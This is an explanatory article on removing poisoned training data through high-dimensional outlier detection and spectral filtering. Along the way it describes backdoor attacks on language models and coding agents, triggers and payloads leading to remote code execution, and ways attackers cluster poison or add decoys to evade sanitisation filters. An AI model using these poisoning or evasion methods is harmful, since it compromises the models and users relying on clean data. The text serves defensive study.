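# Removing poisoned training data with high-dimensional outlier detection

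## What is poisoned training data, and what does it mean to filter it as outliers?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training set to change what the model does after training. Whoever trains the model does not know that the data has been manipulated. One family of defences treats the poisoned examples as statistical outliers. The defender turns every training example into a vector (a list of numbers), looks for vectors that do not fit the rest, and deletes the corresponding examples before training. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that studies corrupted data, goes back to the 1960s, but *Robust Statistics*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026), dates the field's efficient algorithms for long vectors to the last decade.

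A poisoned point is a training example that an attacker has added or altered, and every other example is a clean point. The number of training points is n, and the contamination fraction ε (epsilon) is the share of them that is poisoned.

### How an attacker's examples get in

People who build training sets often gather material from anonymous sources that nobody has checked, whereas most computer security tries to keep strangers out (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, 2020). An attacker can put corrupted files on the web and wait for a crawler (a program that downloads pages in bulk) to collect them. If a system learns from its users, as some chatbots and spam filters do, the attacker can submit bad examples directly. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, so a data filter on the server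 has no examples to inspect.

Web crawls matter most in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treats the crawls' size and lack of curation as the attacker's opportunity. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, uses much smaller datasets, and developers often get them from public repositories or outside suppliers. An attacker needs fewer poisoned examples to contaminate a given fraction of a smaller dataset.

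In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team (a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses) published a warning about this second phase. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned post-training can hijack coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine. The danger it describes is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on somebody else's computer. It names two carriers of the poison, datasets and checkpoints, which are saved copies of trained models. Filtering can only remove poison from the datasets, because a developer who downloads a checkpoint gets a model that has already learned from the bad examples, usually without any training data to search.

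### Three aims of attack

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. Goldblum and colleagues' survey gives the example of SpamBayes, an email filter that learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence. Once the victim trains the filter on those messages, it treats the words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. The attack works by shifting word frequencies, which are averages over the training set.

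Other attackers want to change the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs. In a feature collision attack, the attacker picks an image for the model to misclassify, then slightly alters training images from a different class until the model represents them much as it represents the chosen image. The altered images still look like their own class and are labeled correctly. A model trained on them tends to put the chosen image in that class too. Goldblum and colleagues also describe an attack that changes a speech recognition system's output when one particular person says one particular digit.

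A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in the input. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) compares it to a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if a certain phrase appears. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor by three things: a rule for inserting the trigger into an input, a rule for replacing the correct output with the attacker's output (the payload), and the share of the training set changed in this way. The payloads in *Kerkoporta* are commands that a coding agent carries out. In its experiments, the attacker also trains the model and then publishes it, so the victim cannot filter the training data, but the same definition applies when the victim does the training.

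An attack on general accuracy has to shift some average over the data, at least against a simple model like SpamBayes, but a backdoor or an attack on one chosen image does not have to. A backdoor's author also has a reason to leave the averages alone, since a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs may never get deployed. Much of the theory of robust statistics consists of proofs that an average stays accurate under attack. These proofs apply directly to the attack on SpamBayes, but they help against a backdoor only if the poisoned points, which share a trigger and a payload, also have something in common as vectors.

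### The training set as a cloud of points

An embedding is a vector that a model uses to represent a training example, such as a text or an image. Neural networks compute these vectors on the way to their output, and examples with similar content tend to get similar vectors. The number of entries in the vector is its number of dimensions, d, which is commonly in the hundreds or thousands. The main ideas can already be seen with d = 2, where each training example can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper.

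The mean is the centre of gravity of the dots. The variance in a given direction measures how spread out the dots are along it. If we draw a line through the mean in that direction and move each dot to the nearest point on the line, the variance is the average squared distance of those points from the mean. A round cloud has the same variance in every direction, while a cigar-shaped cloud has the greatest variance along its length.

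The covariance matrix Σ is a d-by-d table that gives the variance in every direction. For a vector v of length 1, the variance in the direction of v is vᵀΣv. The top eigenvector is the direction with the largest variance, and its eigenvalue is that variance.

Suppose 990 clean dots form a round cloud centred on (0, 0), with variance 1 in every direction. An attacker adds ten dots, all at (6, 8), which is a distance of 10 from the centre. The contamination fraction is 1%. The mean moves to (0.06, 0.08), a shift of only 0.1. The covariance matrix, which for the clean dots had 1 in both diagonal cells and 0 elsewhere, becomes

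| | horizontal | vertical |
|---|---|---|
| horizontal | 1.35 | 0.48 |
| vertical | 0.48 | 1.62 |

The two 0.48 entries mean that dots further to the right now also tend to lie higher up. The table's top eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8), which points toward the ten added dots. Its eigenvalue, the variance in that direction, is 1.98, while the variance at right angles to it is 0.99. The ten dots hardly moved the mean but roughly doubled the variance in one direction. A dot shifts the mean in proportion to its distance but adds to the variance in proportion to the distance squared, so a defender may learn more from the variance than from the mean.

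Anyone could pick out those ten dots by eye on a sheet of paper, but people can't view data in a thousand dimensions that way, and an attacker may put the poisoned points where they are harder to spot.

### What the attacker can see and change

Statisticians describe the attacker's powers with a contamination model. In Huber's model, which takes its name from the statistician Peter Huber, the attacker only adds points and does so without seeing the clean ones. Each point in the training set comes from the clean distribution X with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution N of the attacker's choosing with probability ε, so the whole set comes from the mixture

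P = (1 − ε)X + εN.

With 100,000 points and ε = 1%, about 1,000 are poisoned.

Strong contamination gives the attacker more power. As Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define it in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the attacker inspects n clean points after they are drawn, removes up to εn of them and puts any points in their place. Hopkins and colleagues add that the attacker knows which algorithm the defender will run and has unlimited computing power, and they consider this a natural model of data poisoning. Such an attacker can fit the poison to the gaps in the clean data. The attacker can also do damage by removing clean points selectively, for instance from only one side of the cloud. A filter cannot repair that damage because it only deletes points.

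A web crawl is closer to Huber's model, because anyone can publish pages but hardly anyone can delete other people's. The fit is imperfect, because an attacker can read the same public web as the crawler and coordinate the content of a thousand pages, whereas the poisoned points in Huber's model are drawn independently. Strong contamination fits a dataset that comes from a hostile supplier or whose stored files somebody has gained write access to. A crowdsourcing worker who sees some of the other examples and submits new ones falls somewhere between the two models. Planning for strong contamination is the cautious choice, because Hopkins and colleagues rank it as the hardest of the common models for the defender.

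Both models require ε to be below one half. If the clean data could come from either of two distributions with means far apart, an attacker who controls half the data can replace half the points from the true distribution with points from the other. The defender then sees the same even mixture whichever distribution was the true one, so no calculation can recover which half was genuine.

In everyday use, an outlier is a point that lies apart from the others, but Diakonikolas and Kane use the word for any point that does not come from the clean distribution, wherever it lies. A filter uses only the points' positions, so it can find only outliers in the everyday sense. Filtering poison as outliers therefore assumes that poisoned points depart from the pattern of the clean ones in some way that the embedding shows, which an attacker will try to prevent.

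### The filter and how to judge it

The defender embeds every training example and scores each vector by how poorly it fits with the rest. They then choose a cut-off, delete every example that scores above it, and train the model on what remains. The simplest score is the distance from the mean. Another is the distance from the mean along the top eigenvector alone, which in the example above would give the ten added dots much higher scores than almost all the others.

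The cut-off is awkward because the defender rarely knows ε. If the defender deletes too little, poison stays in, and deleting too much costs clean data. Suppose a filter removes 1,500 points from a training set of 100,000 with 1% contamination, with this result:

| | removed | kept |
|---|---|---|
| poisoned points | 900 | 100 |
| clean points | 600 | 98,400 |

Recall is the share of poisoned points that the filter caught, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of removed points that were poisoned, here 900 of 1,500, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of clean points that the filter removed, here 600 of 99,000, or about 0.6%. Even at this low rate, 40% of the removed points were clean, because there were 99 times as many clean points as poisoned ones.

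Researchers can calculate these figures only in experiments where they planted the poison themselves. Even then, high recall does not prove that the model is safe. The filter in the table leaves 100 poisoned points, and an attack may need only a few. ITPro, in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, cites a finding that 250 tampered documents can open a backdoor in a large language model. A better test is to train a model on the filtered data and then attack it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Syros and colleagues pair it with the false-trigger rate, the probability that the payload appears without the trigger. For an attack that uses no trigger, the equivalent of the attack success rate is the share of chosen inputs that get the attacker's answer. A fair comparison also requires the same figure for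 a model trained on the unfiltered data and for one trained on data with no poison, since even a clean model sometimes makes the mistake the attacker wanted.

*A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test of CodeTracer that used several of these measures together. Instead of filtering outliers, CodeTracer starts from harmful code that a model has already produced and searches the training files for the same unsafe logic. Its developers, at the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas, hid a small number of poisoned examples among more than a million Python files. CodeTracer found more than 97% of them (its recall), and removing the files it traced brought the attack success rate close to zero. Help Net Security was more cautious about false positives, because the unsafe patterns in the test, such as switching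 off certificate checks, are also common in innocent code. A low false positive rate therefore depends on which innocent files the testers included.

Filtering can also lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by removing good data. Losing 600 clean points out of 99,000 would hardly matter if they were a random sample, but an outlier filter removes the clean points that look least like the others. If most of the 600 were the only examples in some rare language, the model might become useless in that language without any change in its average score on a general test. Testers therefore need to check accuracy on rare material separately.

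## Why is it not enough to delete the points that lie farthest away?

In the two-dimensional example, a distance cut-off would catch the ten added dots, because about 99% of the clean dots lie within distance 3 of the centre. In a thousand dimensions, a point at distance 10 would be closer to the centre than any clean point.

### Clean points lie in a thin shell

Suppose the clean points follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction) with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. The squared distance of a point x from the mean is a sum of d terms:

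‖x − μ‖² = (x₁ − μ₁)² + (x₂ − μ₂)² + … + (x_d − μ_d)².

Each term averages 1, the variance of a single coordinate, so the sum averages d. Because the terms are independent, the standard deviation of their sum is √(2d), which is small compared with d when d is large. Nearly every clean point therefore lies about √d from the mean.

Take a training set of 100,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, of which 1% are poisoned. The 99,000 clean points typically lie at a distance of √1,000, or about 31.6. About 95% of them lie between 30.2 and 33.0, and even the nearest and farthest would usually be at about 28.6 and 34.6.

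Now the attacker puts all 1,000 poisoned points together at a distance of 31.6 from the mean. Each is exactly as far out as a typical clean point, so it passes any distance test that a typical clean point passes. The clean points lie in all directions and largely cancel out in the average, but the poisoned points all pull the same way. They shift the mean by

ε√d = 0.01 × 31.6 ≈ 0.32.

Without poison, the mean of 100,000 points would have a sampling error of about √(d/n) = 0.1, and Diakonikolas and Kane note that no other estimator could improve on that order of error. The poison's effect is three times as large. More data does not reduce this effect if the attacker poisons the same fraction of it. With ten million points, the sampling error falls to 0.01, but 1% poison still shifts the mean by 0.32.

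A stricter cut-off hardly helps either. Deleting everything beyond 31.6 removes about half of the clean points, and the attacker only has to move the poison slightly inward to avoid deletion. Limiting the shift to 0.1 would require a cut-off of 10, which would delete all the clean data. The defender also has to measure distances from the contaminated mean, which has moved toward the poison. The poisoned points are only 31.3 from that mean, slightly closer than the typical clean point.

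Distance filtering still has some use, because a single point can move an unfiltered mean by any amount if it lies far enough away. Removing such points limits the damage, but the limit grows with √d.

Diakonikolas and Kane say the underlying difficulty is identifying outliers individually. Each clean point also lies about 31.6 from the mean, in its own direction. A poisoned point is unusual because 999 others lie in the same direction, which raises the variance there. A score based on each point's distance does not reflect this.

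### Medians in many dimensions

Instead of deleting points, the defender could estimate the centre with something less sensitive to outliers than the mean. For single numbers, the median works well. If 1% of the values are poison placed far to the right of a bell curve with variance 1, the median moves by only about 0.013, no matter how far away they are. The median can be extended to vectors in several ways, but the versions that are easy to compute lose this advantage as the dimension d grows.

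The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each vector entry separately. Suppose the attacker places the poisoned points 1 above the mean in each of the 1,000 coordinates, which again puts them at a distance of √1,000 from the mean. Each coordinate's median moves by about 0.0127, so the total error is 0.0127 × √1,000 ≈ 0.40, which is larger than the error of the ordinary mean.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the training points. We can picture each training point pulling on it with the same force, whatever its distance, until the pulls balance. The 1,000 poisoned points all pull in one direction. Almost all of the clean points' pull is at right angles to that direction and cancels out. Moving the centre by a small amount m tilts the average clean pull back by only m/31.6, so balance requires

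99,000 × m/31.6 ≈ 1,000,

which gives m ≈ 0.32. The geometric median does no better here than the mean.

The Tukey median avoids the factor √d. If we project all the points onto any line, the median of the projections estimates the clean mean's position on that line with an error of order ε. The Tukey median combines this information from every direction, so its error stays small even in the worst one. Computing it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm stays fast on large problems. Diakonikolas and Kane describe another estimator with the same accuracy that checks a finite set of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d, which makes it impractical in high dimensions. Faster approximations to the Tukey median exist, but they become less accurate as the dimension rises.

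With the poison 1 above the mean in every coordinate, the estimators compare as follows:

| estimate of the centre | error from the poison | worst-case order |
|---|---|---|
| mean after a distance filter | 0.32 | ε√d |
| coordinate-wise median | 0.40 | ε√d |
| geometric median | 0.32 | ε√d |
| Tukey median | about 0.01 | ε |

### Sphere and slab filters

We cannot tell from a wrong mean alone how many mistakes a trained model will make. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) measured the damage to classifiers directly. They studied support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes of examples with a flat boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on both sides.

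Steinhardt and colleagues used two filters. The sphere filter deletes every point that is too far from the centroid (the mean) of its own class. The slab filter projects each point onto the line joining the two class centroids and deletes it if it falls too far from its own centroid, so it ignores directions that do not help to tell the classes apart. In their first experiments, they combined the two filters and gave the defender the true centroids of the clean data. They called this an oracle defence because no real defender has these centroids. An attack that succeeds against it may well succeed against an ordinary defence too.

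They wanted a limit on the damage from every possible attack, including those that nobody has thought of. Their method starts from the loss, a number that is never negative and measures how badly a model fits an example. For a model with parameters θ, they computed

U(θ) = (average loss on clean data) + ε × (largest loss on any point that the filter would keep).

In this formula, ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The second term covers the worst case for θ, where the attacker makes every poisoned point a copy of the surviving point that θ fits worst. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss cannot exceed θ's total loss. The trained model's loss on the clean data is no higher than its total loss. Every choice of θ therefore gives an upper limit on the damage, and the task is to find the θ with the lowest limit.

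The algorithm alternates between finding the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model and adjusting the model to reduce U(θ). The points it finds also form an actual attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the upper limit allows, no other attack can do much better.

The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter deletes no clean points that matter much to the model. The calculation also requires the clean data, so a developer can use it to compare defences in advance but not to certify a training set of unknown quality.

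### Good bounds for images, poor ones for text

Steinhardt and colleagues ran tests on two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens with 784 pixels each. Dogfish contains 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, which the image network Inception-v3 had turned into vectors with 2,048 entries. Even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data (23% of the combined set), none of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. The certified upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%.

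Text was much easier to attack. Steinhardt and colleagues used an IMDB dataset of 25,000 reviews, each represented by which of 89,527 distinct words it contains, and the task was to classify each review as positive or negative. Adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even against the oracle. The upper limit was also much less informative for text. A real document can't contain a fraction of a word, but they ignored this constraint to make the limit computable, which left a large gap between the limit and the best attack they found.

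They attributed the difference to the many words that are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. These words put ordinary reviews far from their class centroid, so the filter has to allow a large sphere, but they do not move the two centroids apart. An attacker can then place a point deep on the wrong side of the boundary without leaving the sphere. The handwritten digits have well-separated centroids, so an attacker has much less room to do this.

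Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) refined this explanation in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*. They argued that the data's intrinsic dimension matters, rather than the number of vector entries, which can be much higher. They defined this dimension as the smallest ρ such that, for every r, the data in any ball of radius 2r can be covered by at most 2^ρ balls of radius r. Points spread over a flat sheet have a low ρ even in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the 1,000-dimensional example, if the clean points varied in only 50 directions, their typical distance would be √50, or about 7.1, and poison at that distance would shift the mean by only 0.07.

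The oracle's knowledge of the true centroids mattered a great deal. When Steinhardt and colleagues made the defender estimate the centroids from the poisoned data, they could still certify both image datasets with up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, their attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The poison moved the centroids, which rotated the slab until it let in points that the oracle would have rejected.

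### Attacks that take the filter into account

Many early attacks were easier to catch because their designers had not accounted for filtering. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks that chose poisoned points purely to maximise a linear classifier's error. These points looked quite different from genuine ones, and removing outliers before training greatly reduced the harm. A simpler attack that only mislabels examples did less damage to an undefended classifier, but it was much harder to detect and did more damage than the other attacks once the filter was in place.

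Ding and colleagues analysed another early defence, DBSCAN, a clustering method that keeps points in crowded regions and treats the rest as outliers. It works best when there is enough clean data to fill its region densely, and the amount needed depends on the data's intrinsic dimension. They also considered choosing a fixed number of points to discard as outliers so that an SVM could separate the rest with the widest possible margin. They proved that even a simple version of this problem is NP-complete, so an exact and efficient solution is unlikely.

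Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then built attacks specifically to get past filters. They tested five:

| defence | points it deletes |
|---|---|
| L2 (the sphere filter) | those far from their class centroid |
| slab | those far from their centroid along the line between the two centroids |
| loss | those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
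| SVD (singular-value decomposition) | those far from the few directions that account for most of the data |
| nearest neighbours | those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender deleted more than that, 5% of each class. Test error still rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a spam-filtering dataset of 4,137 emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The attacks had to work against each defence separately, since an attacker may not know which one the defender will choose. They were less effective on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, consistent with the earlier bounds.

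The attacks kept the poisoned points within the limits that a centroid-based filter would allow, and concentrated them in a few places. A point with several others close by is never far from its nearest neighbours. A concentrated group can also pull a fitted model toward itself, so that its points have low loss and pass the loss filter. If the group is influential enough to determine one of the main directions of the data, an SVD filter treats that direction as normal and keeps the points that lie along it.

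Concentrating the poisoned points made a measurable difference. When Koh and colleagues instead optimised each point separately in one of their Enron attacks, the loss and SVD filters caught many of them, and the error under those filters stayed at or below 11%.

The attacker in the main experiments had considerable advantages, including access to the clean training data and the test set. Without the test set, the two strongest attacks on Enron still reached errors of 16.5% and 19.0%, compared with 22.6% and 23.7% with it. Wrong guesses about the defender's training procedure mattered more for the loss filter, which greatly reduced the damage when the defender used a different loss function than the attacker expected or stopped training after one pass through the data. A defender could benefit from this, but would be relying on the attacker not finding out how the model is trained.

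### What later work changed

These experiments from 2017 and 2018 used linear classifiers, and their results do not carry over directly to large neural networks. The upper limit that Steinhardt and colleagues computed requires a convex loss, which has a bowl-shaped graph, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss of a neural network is not convex. Attack results can also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a later benchmark of poisoning and backdoor attacks, found that attacks that succeed in small-scale tests may not work in realistic settings, and it introduced standard tests for comparing attacks fairly.

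Some later defences with proofs work without identifying the poisoned points. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* discusses Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on different parts of the training set and takes a majority vote. If the parts do not overlap, each added example can affect only one model's vote, so a few poisoned examples cannot overturn a large majority. The drawback is that each model has less data to learn from, so the paper recommends learners that need few examples. In its experiments, varying how the models augmented their training images doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tripled it on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

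## How does spectral filtering find outliers that act together?

In 2016, two groups of computer scientists independently found efficient ways to estimate the mean of corrupted data without an error that grows with √d. Neither group tried to identify every outlier. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that deletes suspicious points in rounds. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) describes one that repeatedly halves the number of dimensions.

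A defender who only wants an accurate mean needs to find the outliers that can move the estimate appreciably, which Diakonikolas and Kane call consequential outliers. Suppose the attacker in the 1,000-dimensional example puts the 1,000 poisoned points at distance 31.6 from the mean, each in its own random direction. These points look like clean ones and may be impossible to tell apart from them. But their displacements mostly cancel, so together they shift the mean by only about 0.01, compared with 0.32 when they all lie in one direction. To shift the mean much, the poisoned points have to lie in similar directions, and this raises the variance along those directions.

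### Why a shifted mean shows up in the variance

Suppose the poisoned points, a share ε of the training set, move the mean by δ in some direction v. The clean points contribute nothing to this shift, so the poisoned points must lie an average of δ/ε from the clean mean in that direction. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The poisoned points therefore add at least

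ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the average squared distance along v. In the example, δ is 0.316 and ε is 0.01, which gives 10.

To get the variance exactly, we have to measure distances from the contaminated mean. Diakonikolas and Kane split it into three parts:

variance along v = (1 − ε) × (variance of the clean points) + ε × (variance of the poisoned points) + ε(1 − ε) × (distance between the two means)².

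If all the poison sits at a single point, the middle term is zero. At distance 31.6, the variance is then 0.99 + 0.0099 × 1,000, or about 10.9. An attacker who spreads the same points along v without changing their average position only increases the variance.

Clean data also has some directions of raised variance, purely by chance. For a Gaussian sample with variance 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory puts the largest eigenvalue at about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 1.21 in the example. The defender can compare this with what the poison produces at different distances:

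| distance of the poison | shift of the mean | variance in that direction | above 1.21? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 | 0.32 | 10.9 | yes |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.08 | no |

Poison at distance 10 still roughly doubles the variance, but at distance 3 it adds only 0.09. In a clean sample of this size, a couple of hundred of the 1,000 eigenvalues would exceed 1.08 by chance, so the defender has no reason to examine the attacker's direction. The poison also does little harm at that distance, because it shifts the mean by only 0.03, less than a third of the sampling error of 0.1.

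An attacker can't do much better by choosing a distance in between. A tight group of 1,000 points raises the variance above 1.21 once it is more than about 4.7 from the centre. At that distance, it shifts the mean by 0.047. Under strong contamination, the attacker could also delete the 1,000 clean points farthest out along v, but this would lower the variance by only about 0.08.

### The filter step by step

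Spectral filtering uses the variance argument both to test for harmful poison and to choose the direction in which to look for it.

1. Delete the extreme points, which lie too far from a rough centre such as the coordinate-wise median. A cut-off of 36 in the example would usually keep every clean point.
2. Compute the mean μ̂ and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the top eigenvector v and its eigenvalue.
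4. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold, stop and keep the remaining points.
5. Otherwise, give each point x the score (v · (x − μ̂))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
6. Remove the points with the highest scores, or reduce their weight.
7. Go back to step 2, because the mean, the covariance matrix and the top eigenvector have all changed.

Step 1 is necessary because a few extreme points can greatly increase the variance. Two points on opposite sides of the mean, each 1,000 away from it, would add 20 to the variance along the line between them without moving the mean.

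The threshold in step 4 depends on the expected variance of the clean data, which the defender must know or estimate. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, describe an existing implementation that uses a threshold of 1 + 3τ ln(1/τ), where τ is the defender's estimate of the contamination fraction. For τ = 1% this gives 1.14, but sampling noise alone can produce a variance of 1.21 in the example's clean data, so the threshold also needs an allowance for that noise.

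With the poison at distance 31.6, the top eigenvalue is 10.9 and the filter scores the points. Each poisoned point is 31.3 from the contaminated mean along v and scores about 980. Clean points score 1.1 on average, and even the highest of the 99,000 would usually score little more than 20, so the poisoned points are easy to separate. After the filter removes them, the top eigenvalue falls to about 1.21 and the filter stops.

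Hopkins and colleagues present the filter as one case of a more general method. The defender lists properties that clean data should have, such as limited variance, and checks whether the training set has them. If it lacks one, the defender finds the examples responsible, removes them, and checks again. The method also has versions for linear regression and clustering.

### Removing more poisoned points than clean ones

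The poisoned points are sometimes closer to the clean ones than this. Suppose the attacker controls 10% of the training set, or 10,000 points, and puts them all at distance 3. The variance in that direction rises to about 1.7, so the filter detects it. But removing every point more than 2.5 from the contaminated mean removes about 1,500 clean points from the two ends of the bell curve along with all of the poison.

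The filter has to accept losing some clean points. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, earlier work on learning a linear boundary from maliciously corrupted data had already removed outliers along the top eigenvector. That method removed only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. Later filters also delete some clean points, but each round removes more poisoned points than clean ones on average.

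In their 2016 filter, Diakonikolas and colleagues did this by comparing the points along v with a bell curve. At most a fraction 2e^(−T²/2) of a Gaussian distribution lies more than T from its mean. The filter looks for a distance T beyond which more than a fraction 8e^(−T²/2) of the points lie, with small allowances for sampling noise and for the error in the mean. It then removes everything beyond T. Clean points can make up only about a quarter of what it removes, so most of the removed points must be poison. When 1% of the points are far out, as in the main example, a suitable T is about 3.7. The allowance for the error in the mean moves the cut-off to about 4.6. The filter would then remove all 1,000 poisoned points and perhaps one clean point.

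This rule relies on the clean points following a bell curve, or at least on the defender knowing how quickly they thin out with distance. If the defender knows only that the clean variance is limited, a few clean points may lie very far out, and a fixed cut-off doesn't always give the best result. Randomised removal avoids this problem.

In randomised removal, the defender gives each point a non-negative value f(x) and removes it with probability

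f(x) / (largest value of f).

The expected number of clean points removed in a round is the sum of f over the clean points, divided by the largest value of f. The same formula applies to the poisoned points. If the poisoned points account for at least half of the total of f, the round therefore removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones on average, without the defender having to know which are which.

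The squared distances along v don't always meet this condition. With 1,000 poisoned points at distance 10, the scores total about 98,000 for the poisoned points and about 100,000 for the 99,000 clean points. If the defender used these scores as f, a round would remove all the poison and about 1,000 clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore set f to zero for every point outside the top εn scores. In the example, the top 1,000 scores all belong to poisoned points, so the round removes no clean ones. A defender who overestimated the contamination at 2% would lose about 90 clean points.

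A run of bad luck could still remove too much clean data over many rounds. To bound this risk, Diakonikolas and Kane track a total, which in the example is the number of clean points removed plus the number of poisoned points remaining. It starts at 1,000, is never negative, and does not rise in expectation from one round to the next. For any random process like this, the chance of ever reaching three times the starting value is at most one third. The total therefore stays below 3,000 throughout with probability at least two thirds.

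Diakonikolas and Kane describe three ways to carry out the removal. The defender can make a separate random decision about each point, or draw one random number and remove every point whose value of f is at least that high. The defender can also avoid randomness by reducing each point's weight in proportion to f(x) and using weighted means and covariances afterward. Down-weighting is guaranteed to take at least as much weight from the poisoned points as from the clean ones in every round, but it may need as many as εn rounds, or 1,000 in the example. Diakonikolas and Kane report that the version with a single random number usually finished in a small, constant number of rounds on real datasets.

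### Decoys and the dimension-halving method

An attacker who expects the defender to check the top eigenvector can add a decoy. Lai and colleagues describe an attack that places a tenth of the poison far from the mean, on both sides, as the decoy and the rest at a single point closer to the mean in a perpendicular direction. In the example, the attacker could place 50 points at distance 31.6 on each side along one line, which raises the variance along that line to 1.99. The other 900 points sit together at distance 8 in a perpendicular direction, where they raise the variance to 1.56 and shift the mean by 0.07. The top eigenvector then points along the decoy line, where the poison has not shifted the mean.

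A spectral filter can deal with the decoy by running another round, because once the decoy is removed, the top eigenvector points toward the 900 remaining points. Lai and colleagues use a method that does not depend on any single eigenvector. They rank the directions by variance, take the ordinary mean in the lower half, and repeat the procedure on the upper half.

The ordinary mean is safe in the lower half because the attacker can add only a limited amount of variance. Once the defender has dealt with the extreme points, 1,000 poisoned points at distance 31.6 can add about 10 to the sum of the variances in all directions. Spread equally over 500 directions, that adds only 0.02 to each, so by the variance argument the shift in the lower half is at most about √(0.01 × 0.02), or 0.014. Going from 1,000 dimensions to one takes about ten halvings. The errors from the different levels are at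 right angles to each other, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of levels, or √(log d). The error of the 2016 filter for Gaussian data does not grow with d.

### Scoring several directions at once

Repeating the filter becomes slow if the attacker uses many directions. Suppose the 1,000 poisoned points form ten groups of 55, 65, 75 and so on up to 145. Each group lies at distance 31.6, in a direction perpendicular to the other nine. The variances in the ten directions range from 1.54 to 2.44, all well above 1.21. The top eigenvector points toward the largest group, whose 145 members score close to 1,000. The other 855 poisoned points score almost zero, lower than most clean points, because they do not extend in that direction. The filter therefore needs about ten rounds to remove all the poison. In the worst case, it needs d rounds.

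Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, replaced the top eigenvector with a weighted combination of all directions. Their weights come from the matrix

U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the contaminated data. The matrix exponential exp(αΣ) has the same eigenvectors as Σ, but replaces each eigenvalue λ with e^(αλ). Dividing by the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, makes the weights add up to 1. The score of a point x is then

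τ(x) = (x − μ̂)ᵀ U (x − μ̂).

We can read this as a weighted sum of the point's squared distances along all the eigenvectors. Directions of high variance get the most weight, but the others still count.

The parameter α controls how strongly the score favours high variance. When α = 0, every direction has weight 1/d, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α approaches infinity, all the weight moves to the top eigenvector, and the score becomes that of the ordinary spectral filter. The score's name comes from quantum entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. Dong and colleagues derive U as the matrix that maximises α times the weighted average variance plus this entropy.

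In practice, they divide Σ by its largest eigenvalue before taking the exponential and suggest α = 4 as a rule of thumb. For the ten groups of poison, this gives the following scores, ignoring sampling noise:

| points | α = 0 | α = 4 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest poisoned group | 1 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| smallest poisoned group | 1 | 2.4 | about 0 |
| average clean point | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With α = 4, hardly any clean point would score above 1.3, so a single cut-off could remove all ten groups in one round. This is not possible at either extreme value of α.

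For their proof, Dong and colleagues used a more elaborate version that also accounts for the covariance matrices from earlier rounds. It needs a number of rounds proportional to (log d)², compared with up to d for the ordinary filter. For d = 1,000, (ln d)² is about 48, although the proof leaves out a constant factor. To keep each round fast, they use random projections of the data to calculate approximate scores without writing out the matrix U. These scores are accurate enough for the proof.

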